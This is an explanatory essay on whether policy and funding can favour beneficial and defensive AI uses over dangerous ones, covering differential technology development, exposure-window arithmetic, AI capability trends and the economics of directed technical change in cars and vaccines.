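# Steering AI by sector: can policy and funding favour beneficial and defensive uses over dangerous capabilities?

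## What steering AI by sector means, and the argument for it

Steering AI by sector means using money, rules, purchasing or access to favour AI in chosen fields over others. Governments, foundations and AI companies all attempt it, usually to speed up uses in health, education or defence against attack and to hold back capabilities that could cause great harm. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, chose not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out Anthropic's plan to give the model first to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws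 in their own systems before attackers obtained a comparable model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort.

### What there is to steer

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model, meaning it was trained for no single task and its abilities carry over to many fields. Anthropic did not train it on security work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the model's skill at breaking into software to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Generality of this kind makes a technology dual-use, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require reading the code, noticing the mistake and working out what an intruder could do with it. When evaluators at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) directed the model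 to attack vulnerable networks in controlled tests, it carried out multi-stage attacks.

Anyone who wants to favour beneficial and defensive uses of AI over dangerous ones can intervene at four points. The first is research direction, the choice of what to work on. A government can fund AI for tuberculosis drugs, for example, or release a scientific dataset that helps such work. The second is model capability, or what a finished model can do, which depends partly on the data and tasks that developers choose for training. The third is access, which covers who may use the model and under what restrictions. Project Glasswing intervened at this point, as does the programme that took over its members in October 2026. Security professionals apply to that programme for one of three tiers and get models with fewer of the filters that block dangerous requests. Giving vetted defenders a capable system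 earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else is called differential access.

That leaves adoption, which is whether people put the results to use. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that the limit on progress had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders know about but have not yet patched.

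### Differential technology development

The theory behind the defensive half of this strategy comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He meant trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to bring beneficial ones into use sooner, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Most later writers call this differential technology development. The central aim is to change the relative timing of technologies so that those that reduce risk arrive before those that increase it.

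Bostrom argued that a ban probably cannot stop everyone from developing a technology with large commercial potential. Leaky regulation may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating nanobots, a hypothetical weapon that would spread through the natural environment. He thought governments and funders could still influence how fast technologies are developed, and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered a development neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it and gained an advantage over its enemies.

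He also put superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human mind, among the technologies worth hastening. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that once they had it, it could help against other dangers. So whether the principle favours speeding AI up or slowing it down depends on whether AI counts mainly as a threat or as a protection.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) restated the principle with existential risk as the explicit measure. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. Under this version, developers and funders should slow the technologies that raise this risk and speed up those that lower it, whether the threat comes from nature or from other technologies. The paper also extended the principle to disasters short of extinction that kill at least 15 percent of the world's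 population or reduce world output by more than half for over a decade.

In the 2019 version, Bostrom also argued that the timing of each technology matters even if every feasible technology will eventually be developed. A protective technology should come before the destructive one it guards against or, failing that, soon afterwards, so that other countermeasures or luck can cover the gap. He acknowledged that buying time does not solve the problem if protection remains permanently much harder than destruction.

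Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a working principle for research funders, regulators and companies. Their paper, *Differential technology development*, calls for "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". They looked at a whole portfolio of technologies and asked which ones make others less dangerous, whereas earlier work on responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. Their model case is climate policy, where governments have pushed low-emission energy ahead of higher-emission alternatives.

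They distinguished three kinds of helpful technology. *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by Anders Sandberg, one of the five co-authors, explains them with familiar examples. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does when it cuts the emissions of a power plant that still burns fossil fuel. A defensive technology leaves the risky one basically as it is and protects people from the harm, like a seat belt in a car. A substitute technology does the same job at lower risk, like clean energy in place of fossil fuel. In AI, training that makes a model refuse to plan a cyberattack would be a safety technology, and a patch for the flaw that the attacker meant to use would be a defensive one.

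Sandbrink and colleagues have since made the claim more cautiously. In a December 2023 revision, they replaced the word "principle" with "consideration" and described it as one lens for producing policy options, which then need a broader review. They also changed the name for the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). However, the later abstracts go further than the original in one respect, since they include halting a risk-increasing technology and the original mentions only delay.

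### Applications and paradigms

Differential AI development is the same idea applied within AI. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, divides it into two parts. Differential application development speeds up chosen uses of AI, such as tools for automated negotiation, and takes the underlying technology as given. Differential paradigm development tries to change which kinds of AI system get built.

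Forethought's example of a paradigm choice is how to build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. A developer can surround a language model with ordinary software that calls it at each step, which leaves intermediate text for people to inspect, or train the whole agent end to end on results, which makes its workings harder to follow. People who prefer the inspectable design can promote it by building impressive systems with it, publishing tests that reward honesty, or pressing for subsidies for it and taxes on the alternative. In the 2022 paper's terms, the inspectable design would be a substitute technology, meaning a lower-risk way to do the same job.

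Early work on paradigms may have lasting effects because later developers build on existing foundations. But Forethought also warns that some designs may win whatever anyone does, that rich companies often develop the dominant ones, and that advancing a paradigm may speed up AI as a whole more than advancing an application would. The line between paradigms and applications is blurred, since an application in one generation can become a foundation for the next. Forethought focuses on applications, and more on accelerating good ones than on slowing bad ones. Acceleration needs no consensus and makes few enemies, whereas persuading one investor to avoid a risky project leaves room for another to fund it.

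### Neighbouring ideas

In late 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published an essay called "My techno-optimism" in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He called his position d/acc, for defensive acceleration, and said the "d" could equally stand for "decentralised" or "differential". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) listed the approach's main fields as biological, physical, cyber and information defence, plus neurotechnology.

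Buterin shares Bostrom's preference for protective technology and adds the condition that it should not concentrate power. The cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained quotes his complaint that both sides of the AI debate have too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". In 2002 Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it makes necessary rules easier to enforce, whereas Buterin wants to avoid centrally run surveillance. Project Glasswing fits differential technology development fairly well, but it fits defensive acceleration less well because a single company decided who received the model.

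A general slowdown is a different policy because it doesn't change the order in which technologies arrive. If every AI project runs two years late, the tool that writes attacks and the tool that repairs software are both delayed by two years. The extra time may still be worth having if laws and institutions improve in the meantime. Bostrom rejected the extreme version, an end to technological development everywhere, as unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. He did favour giving up particular lines of work, such as laser methods for enriching uranium, which would make nuclear weapons material easier to produce while making nuclear power only slightly cheaper. A pause on advanced AI while vaccine factories and software repairs went ahead at full speed would change the order, and so would count as differential technology development.

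Other programmes, known as "AI for good", apply AI to problems such as disease, poverty and schooling. They may do a great deal of good without reducing any of the risks above. An AI tutor that helps children to read, for example, does not make the electricity grid less vulnerable to attack. In 2002, Bostrom worried that people might drift towards what he called feel-good projects, because existential risks cause no suffering today and reducing them is therefore less emotionally rewarding. "Feel-good" is an unfair description of much of the work it could cover, such as developing a tuberculosis vaccine.

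### Two aims

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, uses differential technology development in its own work. But its 2025 foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for AI projects, objects that the original idea looks only at the risks of new technologies and neglects what people lose when progress stalls. The foreword cites Jacob Trefethen, a funder of global health research, who has listed medical technologies that scientists could achieve but will probably not deliver within five years, such as malaria vaccines and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults. Together they would save around 3.6 million lives a year. The argument for publicly funding defences also applies to many such technologies, because companies have little commercial reason to develop them.

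The strength of the objection depends on the version. Both of Bostrom's definitions favour beneficial technologies in general and give priority to protective ones. The 2022 scheme counts a technology as helpful because it lowers a risk, so a malaria vaccine has no obvious place in it unless malaria itself counts as the risk.

This reflects a disagreement about how much weight the distant future deserves. Bostrom held that a disaster that ended humanity's prospects would be so bad that avoiding it should usually take priority over other goals. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose argument appears in the online summary *Differential technological development*, reached a similar view by considering the value of general progress. If the world of 1800 had been replaced overnight with the world of 1900, life in the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but the same things would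 have happened afterwards, only a hundred years sooner. On this view, general progress matters far less in the long run than a change in the order of events. IFP instead emphasises uncertainty, because forecasts about AI have a poor record and the problems people already have may turn out to be the most important ones in the future too. Readers who accept Christiano's long view will want most of the money to go to defences, while those who share IFP's doubts will want to divide it more evenly.

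Steering AI by sector has two aims, increasing benefit and reducing danger, and a project can serve one without the other. Automated checking of published experiments, one of the projects IFP supports, would improve science but would not protect anyone from attack. A stockpile of masks against an engineered pandemic would protect people if one came but do very little for them otherwise. Sometimes the aims conflict, since an AI system that broadly speeds up medical research could also help someone design a biological weapon. Some projects would serve both aims, such as a method for making new vaccines quickly.

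Pursuing beneficial and defensive uses together can attract broader political support. IFP points to the CHIPS and Science Act, an American law that won support from national security officials for its semiconductor provisions and from advocates of public science for its research funding. But such a coalition makes the two aims easy to confuse. A government can count both a tutoring programme and a patching programme as beneficial AI, though only the patching programme makes an attack harder.

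### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for steering AI by sector rests on five premises.

1. **People can change the order in which capabilities arrive.** The technology does not fix the sequence by itself. An AI system that repairs software could become available well before, or well after, one that lets an amateur attack it.
2. **Policy can change that order at acceptable cost.** A grant or a rule has to achieve something that companies would not have done anyway. Otherwise the result is displacement, which means funding work that others would have done, so that little is added. The cost includes any good uses that the policy delays.
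3. **Funders and developers can advance a favoured use without advancing the dangerous one equally.** Spillover, meaning knowledge or capability paid for in one field that becomes useful in another, may occur, so long as the dangerous use gains less than the favoured one.
4. **People adopt the favoured uses in time.** The adoption lag is the time between a technology working and its being widely used. For a defence, "in time" means before serious attacks. A medicine or a teaching tool has no such deadline, but every year of delay costs some of the benefit.
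5. **Governments and companies can delay dangerous capabilities, or defences can outpace them.** Either half is enough, and a policy may rely on some of each.

If all five hold, a well-chosen programme leaves the world with more benefit and less danger than commercial demand would have produced alone.

For defensive technology, a little arithmetic shows how premises 3, 4 and 5 fit together. Let *a* be the date at which attackers get a capability, *d* the date at which a defence against it first works, and *l* the adoption lag. The exposure window, during which attackers have the capability and defenders have not yet deployed protection, then lasts

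*w* = *d* + *l* − *a*

years, or zero if the result is negative. Now suppose a programme brings the defence forward by *x* years, and that spillover brings the attack forward by a fraction *s* of that time. The window shrinks by (1 − *s*)*x*. With *s* at 1 the programme changes nothing, and with *s* above 1 it makes matters worse, which is why the third premise requires that the two uses do not advance equally.

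If attackers will have a capability in two years, and the defence will work in three but take two more to spread, the window is three years. A programme that brings the defence forward by one year, with *s* at one half, cuts the window to two and a half years. Shortening the adoption lag by a year instead would cut it to two years, provided this did not help attackers, and so would a rule that kept the capability from attackers for one more year.

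Delivering benefits requires fewer premises than reducing danger through defence. An AI programme for tuberculosis research can deliver its benefit if premises 1, 2 and 4 hold, even if the same advance helps people who want to build weapons. Its supporters would then have to weigh the lives it saves against the danger it adds. A programme meant to reduce danger through defence needs all five premises. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. The premises are probably not independent, and each can be true of one field and false of another. IFP, for instance, thinks that accelerating defences may be enough in cybersecurity, where defenders can adopt new tools quickly. It thinks parts of biosecurity also need limits on who can obtain the means of attack, because protective equipment and vaccines spread more slowly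 than the worst pandemics.

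## Whether the order in which technologies arrive can be changed

Bostrom's own technological completion conjecture seems to count against the first premise. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless they effectively stop doing science and developing technology. If he is right, a funder who neglects a dangerous capability only postpones it.

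The first premise requires only that technologies can be delayed. This is compatible with Bostrom's conjecture, which concerns what people eventually obtain, not when. Bostrom allowed that the way research money is directed could bring some capabilities sooner. The neglected ones would still come, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding had made the direct route so easy that it took very little effort. He added that the outcome may still depend on the order in which technologies arrive, a point he returned to in 2019.

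Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability could be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or it could be within reach but never developed. In the second case, a delay might become permanent, which is more than supporters of steering need. The conjecture has no deadline, so nothing that has happened so far could refute it.

### Prerequisites, substitutes and unused inventions

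Sandberg's chapter, *Differential technology development*, illustrates the conjecture with inventions imagined long before they were built. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. The capability did arrive, consistent with the conjecture, but more than 150 years late, probably more for lack of money and effort than because of technical limits. Sandberg calls technologies delayed by a lack of investment "sleeping beauties", and another of his examples is the semaphore system for long-distance messages.

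Prerequisites limit how far anyone can change the order. Nobody could have made a telescope before clear glass or a telegraph before electricity, and Emanuel Swedenborg saw in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need an engine powerful enough for its weight. Some prerequisites have substitutes, however. A computer needs switches, but these can be relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. Sandberg also concedes that independent inventors sometimes reach the same result at about the same time, because the preconditions are in place and many people want it. One extra grant then makes little difference. It has more effect where two technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, as Sandberg thinks many do.

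Technologies that arrive early can also affect what comes later, which is known as path dependence. The first technology in a market attracts investment, sets standards that its rivals must meet, gains users who make it more useful to one another, and influences the rules that regulators write. Sandberg describes the completion conjecture as, in a sense, a denial of path dependence over all of history. He accepts path dependence over shorter periods, which are the ones that matter to a government or a foundation.

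In his most striking example, he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks the reverse order would have prevented the great epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas. But Chinese records document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and the practice may go back several centuries further, to the Song dynasty. If it does, a protective technique existed before Columbus sailed and still did not reach the people who needed it.

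People have also deliberately changed when technologies arrive. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme brought the atomic bomb and the Moon landing forward by a decade or more. He considers them poor models, because great-power rivalry drove both and each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a better model in his view. Persistent support helped to start a long fall in panel prices, of about 20 percent for every doubling of total panels shipped. All three cases show that timing can be changed, but they took years of sustained spending, so they are weak evidence of what a modest grant can do.

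### Collingridge's dilemma

Being able to change the order in which technologies arrive is of little use to people who cannot tell which order they want. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is often too deeply embedded in society and the economy to control easily.

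Sandberg gives an example of a badly wrong early judgement. In the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. Since the censors missed the military value of this work, a grant officer could easily misjudge a new AI technique.

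The dilemma applies less to some technologies than to others. Sandberg thinks people can anticipate effects better when the danger follows from a defining feature, when progress comes in small steps, or when a technology spreads slowly. Physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would be more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Cryptographers know that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break nearly all the encryption in use when Sandberg wrote, so they have developed replacements in advance. He is more doubtful about general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and often mixed. AI as a whole is a general-purpose technology, but some of its uses, such as finding software flaws, are much easier to judge.

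Collingridge recommended choices that people can reverse, correct or adapt as they learn more, rather than relying on better forecasting. For a funder, this favours small and varied grants over a single large commitment. A funder also needs fewer powers than a regulator. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, the ability to intervene combines technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A foundation that pays for a defensive tool needs technical competence and some administrative capacity but very little of the other two, so it can act while the technology is still young.

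### Forethought's four levers

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the most detailed case that people can change the timing of AI applications in particular. It argues that broad progress in AI makes many applications possible, but that each one then needs further work before anyone can use it. Because markets will eventually do much of that work, Forethought finds it hard to imagine bringing an important application forward by decades. It expects that extra effort might gain only weeks or a few months for the most profitable or fashionable applications, but thinks the gain could be many months or even years where the commercial incentive is weak or the application is harder to envisage. These figures are judgements, and Forethought does not support them with measured cases.

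It identifies four things that people can change. One is the supply of data and performance tests. Someone who wants AI to help officials avoid serious mistakes could collect known errors for training. Someone who wants to automate research in a field could save working notes and conversations as well as finished papers. A good performance test also speeds up progress, because it gives developers a target and lets a system learn automatically from its own attempts, as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. Forethought suggests that a prize for better tests might sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly.

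A second way to change the order is to build scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and breaks a job into steps, and to make other improvements after the main training. Scaffolding can make an application work before the model could manage it alone, though the next model may not need it. Forethought thinks the effort can still be worthwhile if the months gained fall in a critical period, or if the early version produces data that speeds up later work.

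The third lever is the allocation of compute, the processing power that AI systems run on. As AI does more of the research, progress in a field will depend increasingly on how much compute people assign to it. A company that reserved compute for vaccine design or software repair would bring those uses forward relative to others. Governments and the leaders of AI companies control most of this allocation, so outsiders have to persuade them.

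Fourth, barriers outside AI can keep a tool that works well from being used. Its interface may be awkward, nobody may trust its maker, or a hospital may be unable to share data with it until a separate privacy system exists. Funders can pay for missing parts such as the privacy system, and institutions can prepare to adopt a tool while it is still being developed.

### Markets, displacement and obsolescence

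Forethought also gives reasons why such efforts might change little. The first is that companies may already have taken the best opportunities. Forethought therefore suggests choosing applications that the market rewards poorly. That is sensible advice, but a product with few paying customers may also spread slowly, so a funder who follows it may have to pay for adoption as well as research.

Displacement is harder to deal with. If a foundation pays for a tool that companies would have built, those companies may put their money elsewhere, and progress on the tool returns to where it would have been without the foundation's funding. Forethought answers that this adjustment takes time, perhaps a year or two, and that a temporary lead can be valuable. A successful demonstration might also attract private investment rather than displace it. Both outcomes are plausible, but Forethought offers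 no evidence about how often each occurs. Its estimate of a year or two also seems too long for the parts of AI where investors move fastest.

AI itself may also soon make today's work easy to repeat. A dataset that takes a team a year to assemble might later take an automated system an afternoon. Forethought recommends work that machines will be slow to take over, such as studies that need human participants or experiments limited by the speed of biological processes. An early start on such work keeps its value, because a two-year trial will still take two years however capable AI becomes.

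Lastly, a change in the models can make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier generations of automatic translation tools. Forethought suggests aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, and favouring work that carries over from one model to the next. A high-quality dataset is more likely to remain useful with a new generation of models than scaffolding written for a particular model. Aiming for the near future also reduces the ignorance that worried Collingridge, though it leaves less time for early choices to have large effects.

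### The exposure window in months

The formula for the exposure window shows when a gain of a few months matters. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers will have a new capability in month 12, and that a defence against it will work in month 10 but then take eight months to spread. The defence works two months before attackers have the capability, but it reaches general use only in month 18, so the exposure window is 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 months.

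| Case | Defence works | Adoption lag | Attack arrives | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Month 10 | 8 months | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Research four months faster | Month 6 | 8 months | Month 12 | 2 months |
| Adoption lag cut to two months | Month 10 | 2 months | Month 12 | None |
| Research four months faster, with half the gain spilling over to attackers | Month 6 | 8 months | Month 10 | 4 months |

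Without spillover, saving a month in research or in adoption shortens the window equally. Faster adoption closes the window here only because it can save six months, while faster research can save four. A funder should compare the cost of saving a month at each stage. Forethought's first three levers mostly make a defence work sooner, while the fourth mostly shortens the adoption lag. Attackers may also learn something from research into the defence, as in the last row, but they will usually learn less from work that makes an existing defence easier to install.

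The calculation uses a single adoption date, but some users are protected early and others never are. A defender with one critical system should use the adoption lag for that system, while someone concerned about the whole internet should use the lag for the important users who adopt most slowly.

### What a lead is worth when AI improves quickly

The value of a few months depends on how much AI changes in that time. The research nonprofit METR measures this with time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The time horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, and the model usually finishes much faster than the expert. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI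 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6 ÷ 3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. If a model could handle ten-hour tasks at the start of the six-month exposure window, its successor could handle tasks of about 32 hours by the end. If the horizon doubled only once a year, it would grow by a factor of 1.4 over the same period. Attackers who get six months without opposition therefore gain far more at the faster rate.

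Fast progress also brings different capabilities closer together in time. Suppose a dangerous use becomes feasible at some time horizon and a protective use needs one three times as long. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, general progress would deliver the protective use a little under six months after the dangerous one. If they doubled every year, the gap would be about 19 months. Bringing the protective use forward by six months would therefore reverse the order in the faster case but not in the slower one.

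By the same arithmetic, a lead ends sooner when ordinary models improve faster. If special data and scaffolding let a defensive tool handle tasks three times as long as ordinary models can, ordinary models will match it in just under six months at the current rate, or 19 months at the slower rate. The tool keeps its lead longer if its makers can transfer their work to each new model, which is another reason to prefer good datasets to scaffolding written for one system.

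The doubling time is fairly secure for the tasks that METR measures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If that margin applies to the November estimate, the time horizon grows by a factor of between 2.9 and 3.6 in six months. The horizons were much less certain than the doubling time, and a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the irregularity was in tasks of between two and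 30 minutes, so it matters less for models that already handle tasks of many hours.

There is more doubt about whether the trend describes ordinary work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have a clear test of success. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to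 October than the extrapolations predicted.

This difference probably favours attackers in cybersecurity. Breaking into a system either succeeds or fails, so it resembles the tasks on which models improve fastest. Finding a flaw to repair it is similar. But persuading a hospital to interrupt its services and install the repair involves other people and competing priorities, and has no automatic test of success. There is little reason to expect that part to speed up every 3.6 months.

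According to Forethought, a speed-up that soon fades can still be worthwhile if it comes at a crucial time or helps the application keep improving afterwards. A short lead can also have a permanent benefit. If defenders use a four-month lead to find a flaw and install the fix, the flaw stays fixed after attackers have equally good models.

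## How subsidies, taxes and demand change what gets invented

The second premise is that policy can, at an acceptable cost, change the order in which technologies are developed. That depends on what inventors respond to. According to the theory of directed technical change, companies and researchers improve the technologies they expect to be most profitable, so a tax, a subsidy or a new group of customers can redirect research by changing the expected profit.

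The idea that economic incentives shape what gets invented goes back to the economist John Hicks in 1932. Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) describes two main forces. The price effect draws invention towards whatever is scarce, because scarce things sell for more. The market-size effect draws it towards whatever is abundant, because more people can use the improvement. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily buyers can replace the scarce thing with the abundant one.

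### Why research goes to the leading sector

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applied the theory to climate policy. In its model, the economy makes its final product from a clean input and a dirty one, such as electricity from wind and from coal. In each period, every scientist chooses whether to improve the machines used to make the clean input or the dirty one. A scientist who succeeds makes an existing machine better by a fixed percentage and earns the profit on it for one period.

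Scientists go where the expected profit is higher. The ratio of expected profit in the clean sector (*c*) to that in the dirty sector (*d*) is

Π*c* / Π*d* = (η*c* / η*d*) × (*pc* / *pd*)^(1/(1 − α)) × (*Lc* / *Ld*) × (*Ac* / *Ad*)

Here η is the chance that research succeeds, *p* is the price of the sector's output, *L* is its number of workers, and *A* is the average quality of its machines in the previous period. The constant α measures how much production relies on machines rather than labour. If the ratio is above 1, scientists choose clean research.

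The second term is the price effect, which favours the less advanced sector because its output is more expensive. The third is the market-size effect, which favours the sector with more workers because it buys more machines. The last is a productivity effect. Inventors build on existing machines, so the same percentage improvement is worth more where the machines are already good.

In this model, the price and productivity effects cancel out, apart from improvements made during the current period, so market size determines which sector's research is more profitable. The elasticity of substitution, ε, is the percentage by which buyers shift their relative purchases when the relative price changes by 1 percent. If research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, the profit ratio is roughly (*Ac* / *Ad*)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)). When ε is above 1, buyers shift strongly toward the more advanced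 sector's cheaper product, workers move to that sector, and improving its machines becomes more profitable.

Suppose that α is one third, ε is 4 and clean machines are half as good as dirty ones. The price effect doubles the relative profit from clean research, the market-size effect cuts it to a quarter, and the productivity effect halves it. Multiplied together, these effects leave clean research with a quarter of the profit of dirty research. Every scientist therefore works on dirty machines, which widens the gap and makes clean research even less attractive in the next period, so the profit motive creates path dependence.

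### How long a subsidy has to last

A government can break this cycle by topping up the profits of clean inventors. Suppose that a period of research makes a sector's machines 10 percent better. The conditions that Acemoglu and colleagues derive then give these figures for the example:

| Periods of subsidy completed | Quality of clean machines relative to dirty | Top-up needed in the next period |
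|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 340% of profit |
| 4 | 0.73 | 105% |
| 7 | 0.97 | 16% |
| 8 | 1.07 | None |

After eight periods the government can stop paying, because clean machines are ahead by then and the same forces that kept scientists in the dirty sector now keep them in the clean one.

Delay makes the subsidy more expensive. If the government waits four periods while dirty machines keep improving, the subsidy has to last 12 periods instead of eight, and the first top-up rises to about 840 percent of profit. Growth also slows while the clean sector catches up. In the example, the economy takes four periods to reach the output it would otherwise have reached in one, or six periods if the government delays.

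A temporary subsidy is enough only if the two products are close substitutes, which in the model means that ε is at least 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 in the example. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, a temporary subsidy still moves all the scientists into clean research, but dirty production keeps growing because better clean machines make the whole economy richer and some of the extra income is spent on dirty goods. The government would therefore have to intervene permanently. With ε at 1.25, for example, dirty output would grow by about 1.6 percent per period even though nobody was improving dirty machines. If ε is below 1, the two products are complements, and the subsidy has no lasting effect on where scientists work.

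Even in the favourable case, a temporary subsidy works only if the environment is in good enough condition to survive the transition. Acemoglu and colleagues also conclude that the best policy combines a tax on dirty production, which limits current damage, with support for clean research. Relying on the tax alone would require a rate so high that it distorted the economy more than necessary.

For AI, the encouraging result applies most directly to technologies that substitute for each other. Inspectable agents and agents trained end to end do the same job for the same customers, so if inspectable agents got far enough ahead, developers might keep improving them without further support. A software patch is not a substitute for an attack, because someone who wants to break into a hospital's network has no use for a patch, even a cheaper one. Defences can make attacks less rewarding, but developers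 of defences may need support for as long as attackers keep improving. Serious attacks do increase demand for defences, but only after the first victims have been harmed.

### Fuel prices and car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested the theory on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They counted the patents of 3,412 companies and individual inventors, including only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, which screens out most of the trivial ones. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty.

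Fuel prices vary between countries largely because of taxes, and car makers depend on different national markets. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated an average fuel price for each firm, weighting countries by where the firm had taken out patents before 1986, and compared it with the firm's patents from 1986 to 2005. A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones.

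They also found path dependence. A firm whose inventors worked in countries where other firms had accumulated 10 percent more clean patents produced 2.7 percent more clean patents itself. Exposure to 10 percent more dirty patents reduced its clean patenting by 1.7 percent. They projected that clean knowledge would overtake dirty knowledge only well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level. A permanent 40 percent rise in fuel prices would bring that date forward to 2020, so policy could speed up the shift, but even a large price rise would take 15 years to complete it.

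Aghion and colleagues were surprised to find that public spending on research into energy-efficient transport had no detectable effect on clean patents. This does not rule out an effect from research grants, because they measured national spending and could not tell which firms had received the money.

Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, studied how emission standards and fuel taxes affected car patents from 2000 to 2016. Emission standards require manufacturers to reduce the average emissions of the cars they sell by a given year. The study measured a standard's strictness by how much the average manufacturer had to improve each year before the deadline, and counted it as zero if manufacturers already complied. Strict standards strongly and consistently increased patents on electric and hydrogen vehicles, and fuel taxes also contributed.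 Earlier studies had found no such effect from standards, partly because most of the standards they covered required no improvement from the average manufacturer.

Rozendaal and Vollebergh found no evidence that either standards or fuel taxes reduced dirty patenting, though higher pre-tax fuel prices did. A policy may therefore promote the favoured technology without reducing work on the other one.

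### Vaccines, grants and the cost of changing subject

Medicine offers evidence on demand as well as on grants. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examines three American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable. In 1986 Congress created a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the country's public health agency recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination in full. Officials adopted all three policies to get more people vaccinated with existing products, and had not chosen the diseases for their scientific promise. The policies are therefore a good test of how profitability affects research.

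Finkelstein compared the six affected groups of vaccines with vaccines against 26 other diseases between 1983 and 1999. Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 new clinical trials a year for each affected group. Afterwards they started 1.2 to 1.3 more a year than would be expected from the comparison. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted to the end of the data, so companies were probably not just starting planned trials earlier. After seven years, regulators were also approving more vaccines for the affected diseases.

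For every extra dollar of expected yearly revenue, vaccine companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research and development. At that rate, a government that wanted $100 million of additional research a year would have to enlarge the market by about $1.7 billion a year. Much of that money would buy useful vaccinations, so not all of it should be counted as the cost of the research. But if nobody needs more of the existing product, enlarging the market is an expensive way to encourage invention.

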